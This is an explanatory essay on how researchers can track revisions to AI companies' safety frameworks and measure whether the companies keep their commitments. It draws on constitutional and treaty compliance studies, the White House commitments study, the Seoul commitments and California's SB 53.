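Suppose AI tools double the pace of AI progress, but other obstacles halve it, so that progress looks steady. The test in version 3.0 was whether a model could compress two years of past progress into one, and a coder could reasonably have answered yes. Anthropic explains in version 3.4 that such steady progress wouldn't count as the acceleration it is looking for. However, under version 3.4 the threshold is also met if models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. "Mixed" is therefore a better code than "clarified."

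Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. Coders can use it as another list to check against the archive and the change log.

### Unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

Two other companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having external red teams (testers who try to defeat a system's protections) test its safeguards. By August, it wrote only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also replaced a commitment to immediately notify law enforcement with "we may notify." Coders should record that the February document was a draft, because dropping a proposal is different from withdrawing an adopted policy, even if the wording changes in the same way.

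Google DeepMind's framework previously defined one threshold for automated AI research using the example of progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" instead. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors. These changes all lowered the company's scores.

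This is good evidence that particular commitments became weaker, but not that either framework became weaker overall, because the tables in Stelling and colleagues' paper list only changes that reduced a score. The researchers mainly criticize both companies for not explaining the changes, which leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the companies learned something or backed away from their commitments. They contrast this with Anthropic, which publicly explained its reasoning for version 3.0.

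California's SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a "material modification," it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Coders can record whether both appeared on time, but the law leaves room for dispute about which changes are material. The duty applies to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law. Anthropic has a separate document for that purpose, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy alone may not trigger the duty, and a tracker has to archive both documents.

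### When a rewrite leaves nothing to match

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company explains that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

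Matching clause by clause works badly when a revision replaces a specific rule with a general value. Suppose OpenAI replaces a rule against lecturing users with a general request that models show care. Coding the rule as "removed" would suggest that lecturing is now acceptable, while "moved" would suggest that the rule survives. Coders can instead write a set of concrete situations and apply both versions to each, as Poudyal did with university rules on AI. They need an extra answer for situations that only a general value covers. If many situations once covered by a specific rule now get that answer, the document has become less precise, even if OpenAI wants the same behavior as before.

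### Old questions for new documents

Rewriting a policy can also make the codebook outdated. Questions written for version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would cover pauses and escalating safety levels but miss the regular Risk Reports in version 3.0. Researchers can keep the same questions, which makes the two versions comparable but favors the older one, or write new questions that describe the newer version better but make the scores incomparable.

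Here is an invented example in which four questions about reporting are added to a ten-question codebook:

| Codebook | Older policy | Newer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 10 questions | 6 (60%) | 4 (40%) |
| Revised, 14 questions | 6 (43%) | 7 (50%) |

The newer policy scores lower than the older one under the original questions but higher under the revised ones. A project that kept the older policy's published score and coded only the newer policy with the revised codebook would report a fall from 60 to 50 percent, which is wrong under either set of questions.

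The solution is to recode every archived version whenever the codebook changes, store the codebook's version number with each code, and publish both rows. The results still need careful reading because the older policy gets no points for reporting practices that may not have existed when it was written.

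## Comparing written commitments with conduct

Recoding old versions of a document shows how a promise changed. Checking whether it was kept requires evidence of conduct and a rule for deciding which conduct fulfills which promise. Scholars of constitutions and treaties faced this problem before researchers began studying AI companies.

### Constitutional rights on paper and in practice

In "Sham Constitutions," the legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg compared what constitutions promise with how governments behave. They coded 729 constitutions adopted by 188 countries between 1946 and 2010 for 15 rights, such as freedom from torture, freedom of religion and the right to education. A country earned up to one point for respecting each right it promised. Dividing its points by the number of promised rights gives the share of promises it kept.

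Evidence of what governments did was harder to find than the texts. The main source, a human rights dataset, started only in 1981 and didn't cover every right. For health and education, Law and Versteeg used life expectancy and literacy, so they had to choose the levels at which a government counted as having kept its promise. A poor country could fall short of those levels even if its government was trying to keep the promise.

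Law summarized the results in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (I-CONnect, 2012). Sudan had the worst record, followed by Zimbabwe. Uganda, whose constitution a local law lecturer had just called "an elaborate farce," wasn't among the worst 25. Countries that promised many rights and violated them scored lowest, so a government that promised few rights scored fairly well however it behaved.

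A later project, the Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database, covers 14 rules in 175 countries from 1900 to 2020. For each rule, it matches text codes from the Comparative Constitutions Project with evidence on practice from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), for which more than 3,500 experts rate political institutions. V-Dem's scales typically have five levels, and a government in the top two counts as complying. A government that generally allows peaceful assemblies but arbitrarily bans them in rare cases therefore counts as keeping its promise of free assembly.

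In this database, a kept promise scores 1, a broken promise scores 0, and a rule that the constitution doesn't contain scores 0.5 regardless of what the government does. The table below uses four invented countries to show how this score differs from the share of promises kept. It takes simple averages, whereas the database weights the rules statistically.

| Country | Rules promised | Promises kept | Share kept | Average with 0.5 for missing rules |
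|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 100% | 57% |
| B | 14 | 12 | 86% | 86% |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0% | 43% |
| D | 14 | 4 | 29% | 29% |

Country A ranks first by the share of promises kept, but Country B overtakes it when rules missing from a constitution score 0.5. Under that scoring, Country C rises from last place to third, although it broke every promise it made. In the real data, scores from the two methods correlate at 0.92, probably because few constitutions contain as few promises as Country C's. AI companies vary more in how much they promise, so the choice of method could matter more for them.

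Researchers could also ask experts whether a government respects its constitution. V-Dem does this too, and its ratings correlate at about 0.7 with the database's scores. But the experts decide for themselves what respecting a constitution means, and their ratings, which place China above the United States, don't show which provisions they had in mind. A survey asking whether an AI company "keeps its word" would have the same weakness.

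Most of the rise in compliance came around 1990, as the Cold War ended. Compliance correlates much more strongly with democracy (0.72) than with income (0.26). It is also higher under constitutions that allow a leader who violates them to be dismissed, while requiring officials to swear an oath makes no detectable difference. This comparison adjusts for lasting differences between countries, but a government that accepts a dismissal clause may already intend to obey the rules.

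The number of rules in a constitution has no significant correlation with compliance. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) report that new constitutions with many rights are followed by worse rights protection in practice than those with fewer. They used data from 1946 to 2018, a case study of Russia's 1993 constitution, and a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile. The experiment suggested that the public sees no downside to adding rights. The two findings can both be true, because the database behind the first measures whether governments keep their promises, while Chilton and Versteeg measure how well people's rights are protected.

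### Keeping an easy promise

High compliance may only mean that the promises were easy to keep. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes this argument against what it calls the "managerial school," a group of scholars who had found that states mostly comply with treaties even though enforcement is weak. These scholars attributed most violations to ambiguous texts, limited state capacity or unexpected economic and social changes, and recommended assistance and transparency over punishment.

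Downs and colleagues answer with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals has harmed music education. She attends 15 concerts in her own district and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras with less rehearsal time may choose easier pieces. Similarly, states choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to violate.

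To interpret a compliance rate, researchers need to know how difficult the promise was to keep. Downs and colleagues measure this by a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating what states would have done from their conduct at the time of signing or by extending the trend from earlier years, but admit that both estimates are crude. The DESTA project later applied the idea of depth to trade agreements.

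They also explain why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating leads to two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. In a set of multilateral environmental agreements, depth and enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, which fits this reasoning.

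Researchers disagree about whether selection accounts for the apparent effect of treaties. The best-known exchange concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which forbids members that accept it from restricting payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons estimated that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) adjusted for the conditions that lead countries to accept it and estimated the corresponding reduction at 13 points.

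Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen out governments that expect to break it and constrain those that sign, because their reputation suffers if they later break it. They also show that von Stein had changed several parts of the analysis at once. When they held the rest of her model constant, adjusting for selection reduced the estimated effect only from 16.4 to 12.9 points in the second year after a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar countries that hadn't signed, they found effects close to Simmons's original estimate.

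Their reply also complicates the choice of a baseline. A government may start complying before it signs in order to be sure that it can. If researchers use conduct at the time of signing as the baseline, they will miss this part of the treaty's effect. The same could happen if an AI company starts a safety program while negotiating a public commitment.

Even perfect compliance wouldn't show that a treaty achieved its purpose. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 better ones. It found exceptions for trade and finance treaties and for treaties with enforcement mechanisms. A codebook for AI commitments should therefore record separately whether the company did what it promised, whether the promise changed its conduct, and whether the change reduced the risk.

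### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues mainly answer the first of these questions in their study of the 2023 White House commitments. They started with each company's main documents, such as technical reports, safety frameworks and blog posts. They then used an AI search service to look for more evidence on each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and reviewed the pages it found. A company received a point for an indicator only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 contained enough evidence that it had fulfilled that part of the commitment.

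Around the average of 53.3 percent, companies ranged from Apple at 13.3 percent to OpenAI at 83.3 percent. Scores varied even more by subject:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
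| Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% or 17% |

If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 49 percent, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google, 74 percent to 72 percent.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership itself earned companies credit on two indicators: sharing information with other companies and joining a forum that shares information on risks. Those indicators can account for at most seven of the 34 percentage points.

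The seven companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than the eight that signed that September, by 69.0 to 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. Apple signed in July 2024 and had only about five months.

A company may meet a commitment by doing what it would have done anyway, which is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues described. Every company reported its models' capabilities, as one indicator requires, but companies already have a commercial reason to do that. The automated search looked for actions since the beginning of 2023, about six months before any company had signed. Salesforce received its point for protecting children because of its role in a task force, and the source cited is from 2019. That evidence may well show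 that Salesforce does what it committed to do, but a promise made in 2023 can't have caused that earlier conduct.

Scoring the same indicators on the day before each company signed would have given the study a baseline. Scores for similar companies that never signed would have helped too, since standards across the industry were changing quickly.

### What a one and a zero mean

Zeros for lack of public evidence are hard to interpret because a company could have fulfilled seven of the eight commitments, all but the one on public reporting, without publishing anything. This matters most for security, where disclosing details could help an attacker. OpenAI received a zero for a program to detect insider threats because the search found no evidence of one, but a company with so much to protect could easily have such a program without disclosing it.

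Information sharing with governments is even harder to score from public documents, because only non-public information counts. The researchers could confirm that a channel existed, but not what information companies shared through it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point, for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

Some companies scored zero even though they had offered evidence. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, as evidence that it was keeping its commitments. The researchers gave no credit because the company didn't say that the program covered its AI systems. Readers could count each kind of zero if the dataset separated "no evidence" from "evidence found insufficient".

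A score of one can overstate how well a company kept a commitment. Where a commitment was vague, Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also acted against the commitment. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Encryption also protects privacy, which companies promised to advance in the same sentence of the White House commitments. A yes-or-no code can't show that a company's conduct supports one part of a promise while undermining another.

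Other indicators were much stricter. No company received the point for helping citizens understand AI's "nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact," in the words of the White House text. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no credit because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. For protecting children, a partnership was enough to earn the point. Some of the differences between commitments in the table may therefore reflect how strict the criteria were.

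Some of the evidence of conduct consists of further promises. Anthropic got its point for an insider threat program because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that one exists, and the evidence cited for OpenAI's point for advancing safety research is its own safety framework. Both documents show what the companies planned or said they were doing. Coders should record whether a point rests on a policy, a company's account of what it did, or something an outsider could check, such as a published test result.

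The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis so that every company controlled the evidence about itself. This treats companies consistently, but a breach uncovered by a journalist can't lower a company's score unless the company also writes about it, so a study of broken promises would need the excluded sources.

### Credit for promises that don't apply

The provenance commitment covers AI-generated audio and images, and eight of the 16 companies didn't develop models that produce them. The study gave those eight full credit by default, which raised the overall score for provenance. The other eight companies averaged 84 percent, still the highest for any commitment. Apple accounts for most of the shortfall, with zero on all four indicators.

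A similar default explains why the study reports two averages for the security of model weights. Its abstract gives 17 percent, while a later passage and the table of scores give 23 percent. The difference comes from Palantir. The appendix gives the company credit on all three indicators because it isn't known to develop frontier models, but the text lists it among 11 companies that scored zero.

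| Treatment of Palantir | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Credited by default | 11 of 48 | 22.9% |
| Scored zero | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |
| Left out as not applicable | 8 of 45 | 17.8% |

Leaving Palantir out is the most sensible choice, since a company can't keep or break a promise about something it doesn't have. The average is low under all three methods, but Palantir's overall score drops from 46.7 percent with the default points to 36.7 percent without them. The study reports both figures, in different places.

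The default also seems uneven. Scale AI, which mainly supplies data and evaluation services to other developers, received three zeros for model weight security. Wang and colleagues themselves criticize the White House for giving nearly identical commitments to companies with very different roles.

Of the study's 480 judgments, 35 concern commitments that didn't apply: 32 on provenance and Palantir's three on security. Excluding them lowers the overall score from 53 percent to 50 percent (221 of 445 possible points) and Palantir's score to 30 percent (7 of 23). The overall score changes little, but the smaller denominators are better for comparing individual companies.

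The remaining 50 percent is closer to a lower bound than an estimate of the share of promises companies kept. If every point is deserved and companies also kept every promise scored zero, the true share would be 100 percent. It must be lower, because some zeros reflect evidence that a company did too little, but public documents can't show how much lower.

### Seoul, Grok 4 and disclosure after 2024

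The White House study predates the current generation of models, and no later project has rescored all 16 companies on the same indicators. Evidence on whether companies kept later promises is less complete.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising, among other things, to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Stelling and colleagues assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies, ten from the original 16 plus Nvidia and Magic. The six original signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none when the Future of Life Institute graded it in July 2026.

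The result of ten out of 16 depends on a lenient reading of the promise. xAI had only a draft at the deadline and published a final version in August 2025. The signatories also agreed to set thresholds at which risks would become intolerable, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Coders should record each document's date, status and required contents separately, because a single code for "published a framework" would not distinguish a late or incomplete document from one that fulfilled the whole promise.

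Grok 4 shows how hard it can be to say which promise a company broke. xAI released the model in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. Under the White House commitments, this would have been a clear failure to report on time, but xAI never signed them. It did sign the Seoul commitments, in which companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information. It is debatable whether publishing a model card weeks after release violates that wording.

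The omission would also not appear in an annual dataset, because a coder checking in December 2025 would find the card and record the reporting as done. Recording both the release date and the card's publication date would show the delay.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose method inspired the White House study, measures disclosure more broadly. Its 100 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

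Some of the drop comes from new indicators and from companies scored for the first time, so it doesn't show that each developer became more secretive. The index also doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises. IBM ranks first on the index but scored only 53 percent on the White House commitments. Still, if companies disclosed less, any future score based on public documents would fall, even if their conduct stayed the same.

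### Making promises checkable

Several remedies could narrow the gap between what companies promise and what outsiders can verify. They differ in who sees the evidence and in what happens when a company fails:

| Remedy | Who sees the evidence | Consequence of a failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required public disclosure | Everyone | Depends on the law behind it | The company describes its own conduct |
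| Outside assessors with inside access | The assessors | Usually reputational | The company may control access and publication |
| Deception law | Investigators, then possibly a court | Orders, and in some cases payments | Requires a misleading statement |
| Penalties under California's SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, then a court | Up to $1 million per violation | Companies write the promises they must keep |

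Disclosure is the simplest remedy. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part and whether they changed anything because of the commitment. They praise an Anthropic web page that matches each of the company's commitments to its actions. Such a page saves coders a lot of searching, but the company still decides which actions count.

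Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the developers it covers to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, so releasing a model and documenting it weeks later would now risk breaking the law. In the EU, some of the evidence goes to a regulator instead. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A regulator can ask about details missing from a public document, but outside researchers may not see the answers.

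Outside assessors can check conduct that companies have good reason to keep confidential. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave such assessors internal access. Assessors could, for example, find out who can reach a model's weights or whether an insider threat program really operates, and publish the answer without the details an attacker would want. Their findings could replace many of the zeros in the White House study with a definite yes or no.

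How much an assessor's report proves depends on the terms of the assessment, so coders should record who chose the assessors, which systems and staff they had access to, and whether the company could delay or redact their findings. A report is also evidence only about what the assessors examined. If they examined security and found no problems, their report doesn't show whether the company kept a promise to protect children.

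Deception law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and it has long treated a company that breaks its own privacy policy as deceiving consumers. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about its privacy promises. An AI company that trained on customers' data after telling them it never does would risk similar action.

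This remedy fits other safety commitments less well. It may be difficult to show that a promise about model weights influenced anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription. A company that wrote "we aim to" can also reply that it had that aim, even if it fell short. SB 53 goes further by prohibiting large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

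The fines under SB 53 apply to violations of the framework itself. In the tariff example, a punishment works only if the violator loses at least as much as it gains from the violation. A fine of one million dollars is small compared with the revenue a leading developer could earn by releasing a model a few weeks early, so the fine alone may deter only breaches that bring little benefit. Fines for repeated violations, bad publicity and legal costs would add to the deterrent.

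Fines also give companies a reason to promise less. Treaties partly avoid this problem because states may accept tough enforcement if it binds the other parties too, which makes a deeper agreement worthwhile. A company writing its own framework gets no such promise from its competitors.

A company can raise its compliance rate by making fewer firm commitments. For example, a company that makes ten firm commitments and keeps seven has a compliance rate of 70 percent. If it rewrites its framework after its first fine to include only four firm commitments, and keeps all four, its rate rises to 100 percent even though it keeps three fewer than before. Anyone reporting a compliance rate should therefore also publish the number and strength of the commitments.
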